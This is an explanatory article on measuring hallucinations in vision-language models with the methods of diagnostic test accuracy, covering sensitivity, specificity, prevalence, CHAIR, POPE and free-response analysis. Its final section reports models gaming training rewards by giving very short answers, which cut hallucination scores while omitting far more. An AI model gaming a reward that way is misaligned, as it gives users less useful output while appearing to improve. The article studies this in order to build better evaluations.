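# Measuring ungrounded claims in model outputs with the methods of diagnostic test accuracy

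## What is an ungrounded claim, and how is a diagnostic test's accuracy measured?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and draft reports on X-rays. An ungrounded claim is a statement in a model's output that the given source, usually an image, does not support. Most research papers call this a hallucination. The opposite error is omitting something the image shows. Medicine has long dealt with both kinds of error. A blood test or scan can indicate a disease the patient does not have, or miss one the patient has. Medical researchers measure both errors in diagnostic test accuracy studies, and much of their method also applies to model outputs.

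A photograph shows a kitchen table with a red mug and a pair of glasses on it. A model describes it as "A red mug stands on the table next to a plate of biscuits." The claim about the mug is correct. The claim about the biscuits is a fabrication, meaning the assertion of an object or finding that is absent. Leaving out the glasses is an omission, because they are in the picture.

An omission is not a claim, so it cannot be an ungrounded claim, though usage varies. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) define a hallucination as coherent output that the image or the patient's clinical context does not support, but they also count missed findings as hallucinations. Counting fabrications and omissions separately is useful because a model that describes less of each image will usually fabricate less and omit more, and a combined count can hide this tradeoff.

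### Unsupported is different from false

Whether a claim is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where Holmes lives. The answer "Baker Street" is faithful to the passage, although no such person ever lived there. If the model instead answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address, it is right about the world but contradicts the passage. The same distinction applies to images. A doctored photograph of the Eiffel Tower on a beach supports the false claim that the tower stands on a beach, while a genuine photograph of the tower's base does not support the true claim that it was finished in 1889.

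The word "hallucination" has covered both kinds of failure at different times. According to Liu and colleagues' history of the term, researchers in machine translation first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any part of a summary that the document did not support, even if that part was true. Once models began answering questions without a source document, people also used the word for fluent statements that are wrong.

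*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which distort what the document contains, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add something the document does not contain. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries from the models of that time contained at least one of the two kinds. Most of the hallucinated material was also untrue, but some was true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls the true additions factual hallucinations and says they could improve a summary.

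Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the two criteria into symbols. Let $a$ be an answer, $c$ any single claim in it, and $R$ the reference text. Write $R \models c$ when the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ when it contradicts the claim. An answer then counts as a hallucination (value 1) under one criterion or the other as follows:

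$$y_{\text{faith}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c : R \not\models c]$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = \mathbf{1}[\exists c : R \models \neg c \ \lor\ (\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\text{true}(c))]$$

An output fails the faithfulness criterion if it contains even one unsupported claim. It fails the factual criterion only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific statement that is untrue. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference reads "Canberra". The answer "Canberra" passes both criteria, while "Sydney" and "Canberra, on the coast" fail both. "Canberra, an inland city" fails only the faithfulness criterion, because the added detail is true but isn't in the reference.

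The choice between the faithfulness and factual criteria can greatly affect the measured error rate. Valjakka and colleagues had three small language models answer 300 questions each. A human annotator marked every answer for factual errors, and seven language models, including two of the three that had written the answers, then served as automated judges of the same answers under differently worded instructions. The annotator found errors in 51% of the answers from one model, Mistral-7B. GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of those answers when its instructions followed the faithfulness criterion and 59% when they followed the factual one. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54% with the same faithfulness instructions, so the wording alone did not determine which criterion a judge would apply. Separately, the researchers removed the extra detail from answers and had them judged again. The share of factually correct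 answers that the judge wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, which is good evidence that true elaborations were causing much of the gap.

For image descriptions, the natural criterion is whether the source supports the claim, because a person who relies on a description without seeing the picture cannot tell a lucky guess from an observation. Applying this criterion requires first specifying the source. "A patient with known emphysema" may be grounded if the model received the medical record along with the X-ray, and ungrounded if it received only the X-ray. The source neither supports nor rules out some claims, such as the name of a dog in a photograph. Liu and colleagues would mark such a claim "unknown" rather than a hallucination. By the definition used here, it is ungrounded but not a fabrication, since nothing in the picture shows it to be wrong.

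### The diagnostic accuracy study

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how often a test gives the right answer. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) defines its main parts. The index test is the test being evaluated, and the target condition is the disease or state it should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for deciding whether the condition is present. Participants undergo both the index test and the reference standard, usually within a set period so that the condition has little time to change in between.

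*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) uses as one example a study that compared a rapid antigen test with a laboratory culture grown on two plates. The rapid test was the index test and the culture was the reference standard. A reference standard need only be the best method available. Bossuyt and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for a reference free of error, and few references are. In an evaluation of a vision-language model, the model is the index test, images take the place of patients, and human labels of what the images contain usually serve as the reference standard.

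Each participant ends up in one of four cells:

| | Condition present (by the reference standard) | Condition absent (by the reference standard) |
|---|---|---|
| **Index test positive** | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| **Index test negative** | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

If the question is whether a photograph contains a dog, a "yes" to a picture without one is a false positive, which is to say a fabrication. A "no" to a picture with one is a false negative, an omission. All the usual measures come from these four counts:

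$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{Specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Negative predictive value} = \frac{TN}{TN+FN}$$

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Sensitivity, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of truly positive cases that the test reports as positive. One minus sensitivity is the omission rate. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that the test reports as negative, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. Sensitivity and specificity each use one column of the table, which contains cases with the same true status. Precision (in medicine, positive predictive value) is the share of positive results that are correct, and negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct. These two each use one row, which contains cases with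 the same test result, so they indicate how far to believe that result.

The last measure, Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. A test that ignores the patient and comes up positive at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, so its J is zero. The same is true at any other percentage, so a test that carries no information scores zero, while a perfect test scores one.

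A judge that looks for errors in answers is itself a test, so the GPT-5.4 figures above can be used to calculate its accuracy. The target condition is a factual error, which the human annotator found in 153 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers. Under the faithfulness instructions, the judge flagged all 153 faulty answers, a sensitivity of 100%, but also 144 of the 147 sound ones, a specificity of 2%. This gives a J of 0.02, so the judge was close to useless for this purpose. Under the factual instructions, it flagged 136 of the 153 faulty answers and 40 of the 147 sound ones, which gives a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 73% and a J of 0.62. As Valjakka and colleagues acknowledge, the 144 flags are mistakes only relative to the annotator's criterion. Many of them could be correct against a reference standard based on support.

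### How prevalence changes precision

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the target condition is truly present. Precision depends directly on prevalence, and people can overlook this. Suppose a model reports whether a chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung, with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%. Three hospitals each run it on 1,000 X-rays. The condition is present in half of the X-rays at the first hospital, a tenth at the second and a hundredth at the third.

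| Prevalence | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 50 | 450 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 | 10 | 90 | 810 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 9 | 1 | 99 | 891 | 8.3% | 99.9% |

J is 0.8 in every row, and the model has not changed. Yet at the first hospital one in ten of its reports of a collapsed lung is a fabrication, and at the third it is eleven in twelve. The healthy X-rays at the third hospital are so numerous that a 10% error rate among them produces far more false reports than there are true cases to find. With prevalence written as $p$, the general formula is

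$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1-\text{specificity})(1-p)}$$

A positive result multiplies the odds that the condition is present by sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Odds of 1 to 1 become 9 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is the 8.3% probability in the last row. A reader therefore needs to know how common the findings were in the test images before applying a figure such as "10% of the model's positive findings were hallucinated" elsewhere.

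The example holds sensitivity and specificity constant to isolate the effect of prevalence. However, Bossuyt and colleagues state that the two are not fixed properties of a test, because they vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A hospital with fewer collapsed lungs will probably also see a different mix of cases that are easy and hard to detect.

### STARD and QUADAS

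Readers can only allow for such things if researchers disclose them, and researchers often did not. In 2003 a group of researchers and journal editors published STARD, the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy, which lists the minimum that a report of a diagnostic accuracy study should contain. More than 200 biomedical journals adopted it, according to *Updating standards for reporting diagnostic accuracy* (Korevaar, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). Reporting improved slightly: Bossuyt and colleagues cite an average gain of 1.4 reported items out of the 25 then on the list. The 2015 revision took in newer evidence about bias and made the list easier to use, but it still had gaps where the test was an AI system. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (Sounderajah, Ashrafian and colleagues, 2021) pointed to unclear accounts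 of how developers had processed their data and to inconsistent use of the word "validation". STARD-AI, published in September 2025, was written to address these gaps. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, consulted more than 240 people and added 18 new or modified items, with particular attention to datasets, the AI test itself and algorithmic bias.

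STARD guides researchers in writing up a study, while QUADAS, which also dates from 2003, helps reviewers judge whether a study's design could have distorted its accuracy figures and whether those figures apply to the question at hand. The current version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), rates each accuracy estimate separately, whereas its predecessor rated whole studies. *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2020) warns against using a reporting checklist as a quality score. Researchers can properly report that they compared severe cases with healthy volunteers, but their accuracy figures may still be inflated, as Cohen and colleagues point out. The Cochrane Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, also separated reporting from quality when it adapted the original QUADAS, dropping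 three items that concerned reporting. Reviewers still need good reporting to judge a study's quality. When *Evaluation of QUADAS* (Whiting, Weswood and colleagues, 2006) asked 20 reviewers about the tool, a recurring complaint was that the studies were too poorly reported to judge.

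## How can a model's description of an image be scored as a test result?

A diagnostic accuracy study needs an index test and a target condition, and hallucination studies differ in what they use for each. Some, which can be called model studies, use the vision-language model as the index test and something in the image, such as a fracture, as the target condition. Detector studies use a hallucination detector or an automated judge as the index test and an ungrounded claim in a model's text as the target condition.

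"False positive" means something different in each of the two. The model's description of the earlier kitchen photograph correctly mentioned a red mug, included a plate of biscuits that wasn't there and left out a pair of glasses.

| | Model study | Detector study |
|---|---|---|
| **True positive** | Model reports the mug | Detector flags the biscuits |
| **False positive** | Model reports the biscuits (fabrication) | Detector flags the mug (false alarm) |
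| **False negative** | Model leaves out the glasses (omission) | Detector lets the biscuits pass |
| **True negative** | Model does not report a cat | Detector lets the mug pass |

Wang and Li (2026) did both kinds of study in *HalluCXR*. They ran six models on 856 chest X-rays and compared an automated judge with human annotators on 210 of the outputs. The annotators found hallucinations in 172 outputs. The judge flagged 171 of these, but also 34 of the 38 clean ones. Wang and Li report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, of 0.907, but a judge that flagged every output would score 0.90. The judge's specificity was 4 out of 38, or 11%, and its Youden's J was 0.10. Thirty-eight clean outputs are too few to estimate the specificity precisely, but they are enough to show that the F1 score is not good evidence of the judge's accuracy here. The headline hallucination rates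 in *HalluCXR* come from keyword matching and do not depend on this judge.

Readers can't tell which design a study has from the wording of its questions. *Med-StepBench* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) paired body scans with statements, some accurate and some deliberately corrupted, and had vision-language models judge whether each statement agreed with the scan. Some items are about whether a given organ appears in the image, and these would suit a model study equally well. If a model accepts that kidneys appear in a scan of the head and neck, a model study would record a false positive because the model reported an absent organ, while a detector study would record a false negative because the model missed a corrupted statement. Readers therefore can't interpret a published sensitivity without knowing which outcome the researchers called positive. Accuracy also depends on the mix of statements.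 *Med-StepBench* has about 2.3 corrupted statements for every accurate one, so a model that rejected every statement would be right about 70% of the time.

The rest of this section mostly concerns model studies, where the text itself has to become a test result.

### From free text to table entries

A yes or no answer can go directly into the two-by-two table, but a written description has to be coded first. Researchers split the text into claims about single objects or findings, match each claim to a label on a list, decide whether the text affirms, denies or hedges it, and compare the result with the reference standard.

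Suppose the list has ten findings, and according to the reference standard an X-ray shows three of them: an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a nodule. A model writes: "The heart is enlarged. There is a collapsed lung on the right and a fractured rib. No pleural effusion. Possible pneumonia."

| Finding | In the text | In the image | Table entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Affirmed | Present | True positive |
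| Collapsed lung | Affirmed | Absent | False positive |
| Fractured rib | Affirmed | Absent | False positive |
| Pleural effusion | Denied | Present | False negative |
| Nodule | Not mentioned | Present | False negative |
| Pneumonia | Hedged | Absent | Indeterminate |
| Four other findings | Not mentioned | Absent | Four true negatives |

Denying an effusion that is present and failing to mention a nodule both count as false negatives, but only the denial is an ungrounded claim. A study can count the two separately, since a false "no pleural effusion" may stop a reader from looking, while an omission doesn't rule the finding out.

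Negation is the step most likely to go wrong in medical text, because radiology reports consist largely of statements that a finding is absent. A program that only looked for the word "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) would count "no pneumothorax" as a fabrication when the X-ray is healthy. Wang and Li therefore search for 12 findings together with phrases such as "no evidence of" and "ruled out". They compared this matching with human annotations of 250 outputs. Of the outputs it flagged, 97.6% contained a hallucination, and it flagged 94.3% of all the outputs that contained one. The matching cannot detect an error about a finding that is present. If an effusion is on the left and the model puts it on the right, the keyword still matches and the entry counts as a true positive. Their automated judge, which read the radiologist's report as well as the labels, recorded 1,299 location errors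 across five models.

A language model can also do the splitting and matching. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one to decide whether the main answer to a question agrees with the reference answer, and then to count any further claims that contradict the image. This method handles paraphrase better than a keyword list, but the judging model is itself a fallible test, and its errors affect the score.

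### Units of analysis

The unit of counting can be the claim, the finding on the list, the whole response or the image, and each gives a different rate for the same text. In an invented example, a model writes two reports on each of 100 X-rays. Each X-ray shows two of the ten findings on the list. The 200 reports contain 400 positive claims, of which 340 are correct and 60 are fabrications. The fabrications appear in 45 reports, which cover 35 X-rays.

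| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 60 fabrications / 1,600 chances to fabricate (8 absent findings × 200 reports) | 3.75% |
| Claim | 60 fabrications / 400 positive claims | 15% |
| Response | 45 reports with a fabrication / 200 reports | 22.5% |
| Image | 35 X-rays with a fabrication in either report / 100 X-rays | 35% |

All four could appear in an abstract as "the hallucination rate". The finding-level figure is one minus specificity, and the claim-level figure is one minus precision. The other two rise with the number of chances to go wrong. If a model fabricates any given absent finding with probability $f$, and $m$ findings are absent, then the probability of at least one fabrication in a report is

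$$1-(1-f)^m$$

provided the errors are independent. With $f$ = 3% and 12 absent findings, 31% of reports contain a fabrication.

In medicine, a test's specificity also depends on the unit being counted. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled, phase II dose-finding study* tested a heart drug given before CT scans of the coronary arteries. In the placebo group, the same scans had a specificity of 81.0% per patient (17 of 21) and 95.6% per artery (130 of 136). A healthy patient counts as correctly cleared only if the scan gives no false alarm in any artery, so a few false alarms among many arteries produce false positives in a larger share of patients.

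In Wang and Li's data, GPT-5.1 made at least one error in 86.9% of its open descriptions but in only 29.8% of its answers to yes or no questions about the same X-rays. Wang and Li attribute the lower rates for yes or no questions to shorter outputs and recommend such questions as a first defense against hallucination. Part of the drop probably occurs because a description can be wrong about any of 12 findings, while a yes or no answer can be wrong about only one.

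A description can also be scored by sentence. *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) scores a short answer as a whole but scores a report sentence by sentence and takes the average. A model can improve this average by adding sentences that are unlikely to be wrong, without removing any errors.

The unit also affects how certain a result is, because claims about the same image tend to be right or wrong together. Wang and Li give a confidence interval of 60.0% to 63.8% for the lowest of their six overall rates, 61.9%. That width matches what you get by treating a model's 2,568 outputs as independent. But the model produced three outputs for each X-ray, and the 856 X-rays came from 220 patients, so the true uncertainty is likely to be larger.

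### CHAIR

Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, divide benchmarks into generative ones, which score free-form responses, and discriminative ones, which test whether a model can verify particular details. CHAIR, which is generative, and POPE, which is discriminative, are early benchmarks that still shape how researchers count ungrounded claims. In both, the vision-language model is the index test.

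Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It uses photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection in which annotators have outlined and labeled 80 types of object. A program splits each caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and maps synonyms onto the 80 types, so that "player" becomes "person". It treats "hot dog" as a single term so that it doesn't count a dog.

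The reference list for each photograph combines the outlined objects with those that people mentioned in their own captions. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both sources. The annotators had outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people writing captions often leave out objects that are plainly visible. With either source alone, CHAIR counted correct mentions as hallucinations. The program then calculates two scores:

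$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

One model's caption read "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a *bench*", but the image contained no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is wrong, so CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is 0.33 and CHAIR<sub>s</sub> is 1.00.

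In terms of the two-by-two table, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> is FP / (TP + FP), or one minus precision. Neither score counts omissions, so a model can reach a perfect score by mentioning only the most obvious objects. Rohrbach and colleagues reasoned that a caption is a summary and need not list everything, although they also called for measures that include missed salient objects.

Since 2018, the unit scored by CHAIR<sub>s</sub> has changed from a single sentence to a whole description. Captions in 2018 averaged about nine words, so one sentence was the whole response. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) asks models for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reports the share of descriptions with at least one hallucinated object, though it still calls the score "sentence-level". A long description has many more chances to include a hallucinated object than a nine-word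 caption, so scores from the two periods are not comparable.

Small changes to the prompt can change the scores. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked an early version of the model LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". With the second prompt, the average length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 10.5% to 18.8%, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 32.7% to 62.7%.

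### POPE

To avoid this dependence on prompts and length, Li and colleagues built POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. It replaces the description with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" They drew 500 MSCOCO photographs with more than three labeled objects each and wrote six questions per photograph. Three concern objects that the labels list as present, so the right answer is "yes", and three concern objects that the labels do not list, so the right answer is "no". (Labels can be wrong, a problem for a later section.)

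The absent objects come from three sampling procedures, which produce questions of different difficulty and so change the mix of cases. Random sampling takes any absent object. Popular sampling takes the absent objects that are most frequent in the whole collection. Adversarial sampling takes the absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the photograph, such as a keyboard when there is a laptop. Each procedure yields 3,000 questions per image collection. The full benchmark uses three collections, for a total of 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

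The scores are accuracy, precision, recall, the share of "yes" answers and, as the main measure,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Because half of the questions have the answer "yes", the published percentages are enough to reconstruct the full table. For the random questions, four of the models from 2023 come out as follows:

| Model | TP | FN | FP | TN | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | F1 |
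|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 1,409 | 91 | 247 | 1,253 | 93.9% | 83.5% | 0.77 | 89.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 1,240 | 260 | 405 | 1,095 | 82.7% | 73.0% | 0.56 | 78.9% |
| LLaVA | 1,497 | 3 | 1,364 | 136 | 99.8% | 9.1% | 0.09 | 68.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 1,500 | 0 | 1,499 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 66.7% |

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to all but one of the 3,000 questions. Its answers carry no information about the images, yet its F1 score is two thirds. J and specificity are both near zero, which makes the failure obvious, but Li and colleagues did not report specificity.

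This affects their evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. They tried four wordings of the question on LLaVA and found F1 scores between 66.7% and 68.7%, while four caption prompts moved CHAIR<sub>i</sub> between 10.5% and 18.8%. But LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, and a model that always answers "yes" scores 66.7% however the question is worded. Yan and colleagues ran a harder test by negating the questions, which reversed the correct answers. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, which is chance level, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 32.5% to 2.1%. Otter's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 46.1%, while its share of "yes" answers stayed about the same. Across 20 model versions, scores on the original and negated questions had a correlation of only 0.36, although repeating the original questions gave almost identical results. POPE is therefore highly repeatable,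 but for the weaker models of that period, its scores reflected habits of answering as much as any perception of objects.

The even split between "yes" and "no" questions at least makes such habits visible. In Wang and Li's yes-or-no questions about X-rays, by contrast, the right answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a model that always answered "yes" would have had an error rate of 21%. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT had the lowest error rates, 20.8% and 20.9%, but their J values were only about 0.05 and 0.00. GPT-5.1 had a higher error rate, 29.8%, but its J was 0.48, which means it was far better at telling a present finding from an absent one.

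### The missing true negatives

The main objection to treating open text as a test result is that its true negatives can't be counted. A description of a kitchen with three chairs is correct not to mention a giraffe, a piano or a fourth chair, and the number of things it rightly leaves out has no limit. Without a count of true negatives, it is impossible to calculate specificity, negative predictive value or Youden's J, or to draw an ordinary receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold for a positive result changes.

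One solution is to use a fixed list of findings. Wang and Li checked 856 X-rays for 12 findings, which gives 10,272 pairs of image and finding. The labels mark 1,382 of these as present and 308 as uncertain. If a model doesn't mention one of the remaining 8,582, that counts as a true negative, so Wang and Li could calculate complete operating points for a combination of the six models. When they accepted findings mentioned by at least two models, sensitivity was 70.0% and the false positive rate was 14.9%. Precision was only 42.3% because of the low prevalence, as described earlier.

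When a description is scored against a closed list of findings, specificity depends on the list's length, which is arbitrary. A model that fabricates one finding on every normal X-ray has a specificity of 91.7% on a list of 12 findings and 98.8% on a list of 80, if it never mentions the added findings. Specificities are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same list, and they do not cover claims outside it. Scoring an unmentioned finding as a "no" is also somewhat artificial, because a model that does not mention a fracture might still say "yes" when asked about one.

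Precision and recall avoid the empty cell because neither uses true negatives. Recall still requires a list of what is present, but that list is finite. The pair suits captions well, and precision is already available as 1 − CHAIR<sub>i</sub>. As the POPE table shows, however, precision and F1 have no fixed value for an uninformative test. They shift with prevalence, so a study that reports them should also report the scores of a model that always answers "yes" on the same images.

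Radiology offers a more developed answer, because a radiologist looking for nodules faces the same difficulty. The reader may mark any number of spots on a scan, and nobody can count the spots that the reader rightly left unmarked. Ordinary ROC analysis works only when each case gets a single verdict. Free-response ROC analysis instead uses two quantities, which *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* defines as

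$$\text{Lesion localization fraction} = \frac{\text{lesions correctly marked}}{\text{all lesions}}$$

$$\text{Non-lesion localization fraction} = \frac{\text{false marks}}{\text{all cases}}$$

The first is sensitivity per lesion. The second, despite its name, is an average count, which *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS* notes has no upper limit. Plotting one against the other at different levels of the reader's confidence gives the free-response curve.

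This method applies directly to text. In the invented example above, the model reported 340 of the 400 findings present and made 60 fabrications in 200 reports, which gives a point at 0.85 sensitivity and 0.30 fabrications per report. Calculating this point doesn't require deciding how many absent findings the reports correctly left out. *CT-to-PET Synthesis in the Head–Neck and Thoracic Region* uses the same kind of count for a model that generates PET scans from CT scans. It treats the average number of false lesions per scan as a primary indicator of "hallucination" risk and reports it alongside lesion precision and recall.

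An average error count may not show whether the errors are spread across many responses or concentrated in a few. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, a study of software that searches brain scans for lesions, therefore distinguishes the mean number of false marks per healthy person from the share of healthy people with any false mark. A curve drawn with the share instead of the mean has an axis that ends at one, so the area under it can serve as a summary score. Another variant gives the lesions within each patient weights that sum to one, so that patients with many lesions don't dominate the result. The same weighting would keep photographs with many objects from dominating a caption benchmark.

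Drawing a whole curve requires a confidence rating for every mark, but descriptions rarely include these ratings. Wang and Li asked the models to state their confidence from 0% to 100%, but got one figure per response rather than one per claim. Qwen2-VL gave 100% in 89% of its responses, so most of them could not be ranked against each other. Until models supply usable confidence ratings for individual claims, most studies can report only a single free-response point. The number of false marks per image also depends on the images and the length of the description, so models can be compared fairly only when they describe the same images under the same instructions.

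### Hedged answers and refusals

The sample report above ended with "Possible pneumonia", which is neither a yes nor a no. Other responses are refusals. Many scoring schemes don't account for either. CHAIR counts a refusal as a caption with no hallucinated objects, so a model could halve its CHAIR<sub>s</sub> by refusing to describe a random half of the images. POPE looks for the word "yes" or "no" in the answer, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that responses without either word may be scored incorrectly.

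Diagnostic researchers have the same trouble with blurred scans and borderline results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* advises against excluding them, since the cases that remain may be mostly the clear-cut ones. It recommends a three-by-two table with a separate row for indeterminate results. Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, provide the numbers for such a table. They gave GPT-5 standardized written descriptions of 300 masses near the ovaries, without the ultrasound images, and asked whether each was benign or malignant. Laboratory examination of the removed tissue was the reference standard. With the basic set of descriptors, the results were:

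| GPT-5's answer | Malignant (155) | Benign (145) |
|---|---|---|
| **Malignant** | 112 | 24 |
| **Inconclusive** | 14 | 13 |
| **Benign** | 29 | 108 |

The accuracy depends on what happens to the 27 cases in the middle row:

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 79.4% | 81.8% | 0.61 |
| Count them as "benign" | 72.3% | 83.4% | 0.56 |
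| Count them as "malignant" | 81.3% | 74.5% | 0.56 |
| Count them all as errors | 72.3% | 74.5% | 0.47 |

The last rule, called the intention-to-diagnose approach, counts an inconclusive result as a false negative if the condition is present and a false positive if it is absent. Soccio and colleagues used it for their main analysis and reported results under the first rule as a check.

The choice can reverse a ranking. The same study included the Simple Rules, a checklist of ultrasound features that did not apply to 74 of the 300 masses. Among the cases where each method gave an answer, the Simple Rules were right 88% of the time and GPT-5 was right 81% of the time. Over all 300 cases, the Simple Rules were right 67% of the time and GPT-5 was right 73% of the time.

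Intention-to-diagnose is deliberately harsh. In *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) found in simulations that it underestimates accuracy, and proposed a statistical model that handles non-evaluable results explicitly. It also shouldn't be the only rule for scoring model outputs, because "possible pneumonia" on a healthy X-ray is a milder error than "pneumonia", and a refusal asserts nothing about the image. The three-by-two table keeps these cases separate, so readers can apply whichever rule fits their use.

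The reference standard can also be indeterminate, which makes the table three by three. Wang and Li used labels that include an "uncertain" category. They did not count mentioning an uncertain finding as a fabrication or leaving it out as an omission. Treating uncertain findings as absent raised the hallucination rates by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

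## What does a single hallucination rate hide?

Suppose a model describes every chest X-ray with the sentence "This is a chest X-ray." It never fabricates a finding, so its specificity is 100%. It also misses every disease, so its sensitivity and Youden's J are both zero. A study that reported only the share of responses containing a fabrication would rank this model first.

No useful model is that silent, but several common ways of reducing hallucination make models say less, and the rate alone doesn't show how much less.

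### Lowering the rate by saying less

The simplest way to lower a hallucination rate is to cut descriptions short. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 400 photographs with limits of 128 and 64 tokens per caption. The share of captions with a hallucinated object was 51% with the 128-token limit and 28% with the 64-token limit.

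Training can do the same if it rewards only the absence of fabrications. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of output with higher rewards more likely. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) compares precision with F1, which also depends on recall, as rewards for training InstructBLIP, one of the 2023 models in the POPE table above.

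| Reward | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.1% | 71.3% |
| Precision only | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| F1 | 6.8% | 70.2% |

The two trained versions differ by half a point on CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, but one names seven in ten of the labeled objects and the other two in ten. The last row also shows that a model can fabricate less without omitting much more. However, that result comes from a single training run, and the reward used the same kind of object labels as the test.

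Newer models also exploit such rewards. *SARGO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B gave extremely short answers when a check on response quality was removed from the reward. The share of hallucinated objects dropped to 1.7%, but coverage of the labeled objects also fell, from 76.2% under the full reward to 58.0%. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports that captions became much shorter when each one was given a single overall score.

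The problem also occurs in speech recognition. The Whisper model sometimes produces words when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) examines a version trained on additional recordings without speech. That version produced text for 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for the standard large model. But it recovered only 41.1% of spoken phrases, while the model it was built from recovered 69.8%. It had become less likely to produce text whether or not there was speech.

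In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) measured how much of the published improvement in four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B came from saying less. Developers had trained these versions on pairs of preferred and rejected answers to make them hallucinate less. All four hallucinated less than the original, and they also named fewer kinds of object.

At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, including one that ends the text. Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to that token's score, and increased the constant until the model's recall matched that of a trained version. Lee then compared the two models' CHAIR<sub>i</sub> scores.

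One trained version, RLAIF-V, lowered CHAIR<sub>i</sub> from 14.4% to 3.4%, an improvement of 11.0 points, but its recall was 68.4%, against 80.5% for the original. Stopping the original model's output early enough to match that recall lowered CHAIR<sub>i</sub> by 6.7 points, 61% of that improvement, without any training. Early stopping reproduced between 58% and 86% of the improvement for three of the four trained versions, on two sets of 500 photographs. The fourth improved too little for the percentage to mean much.

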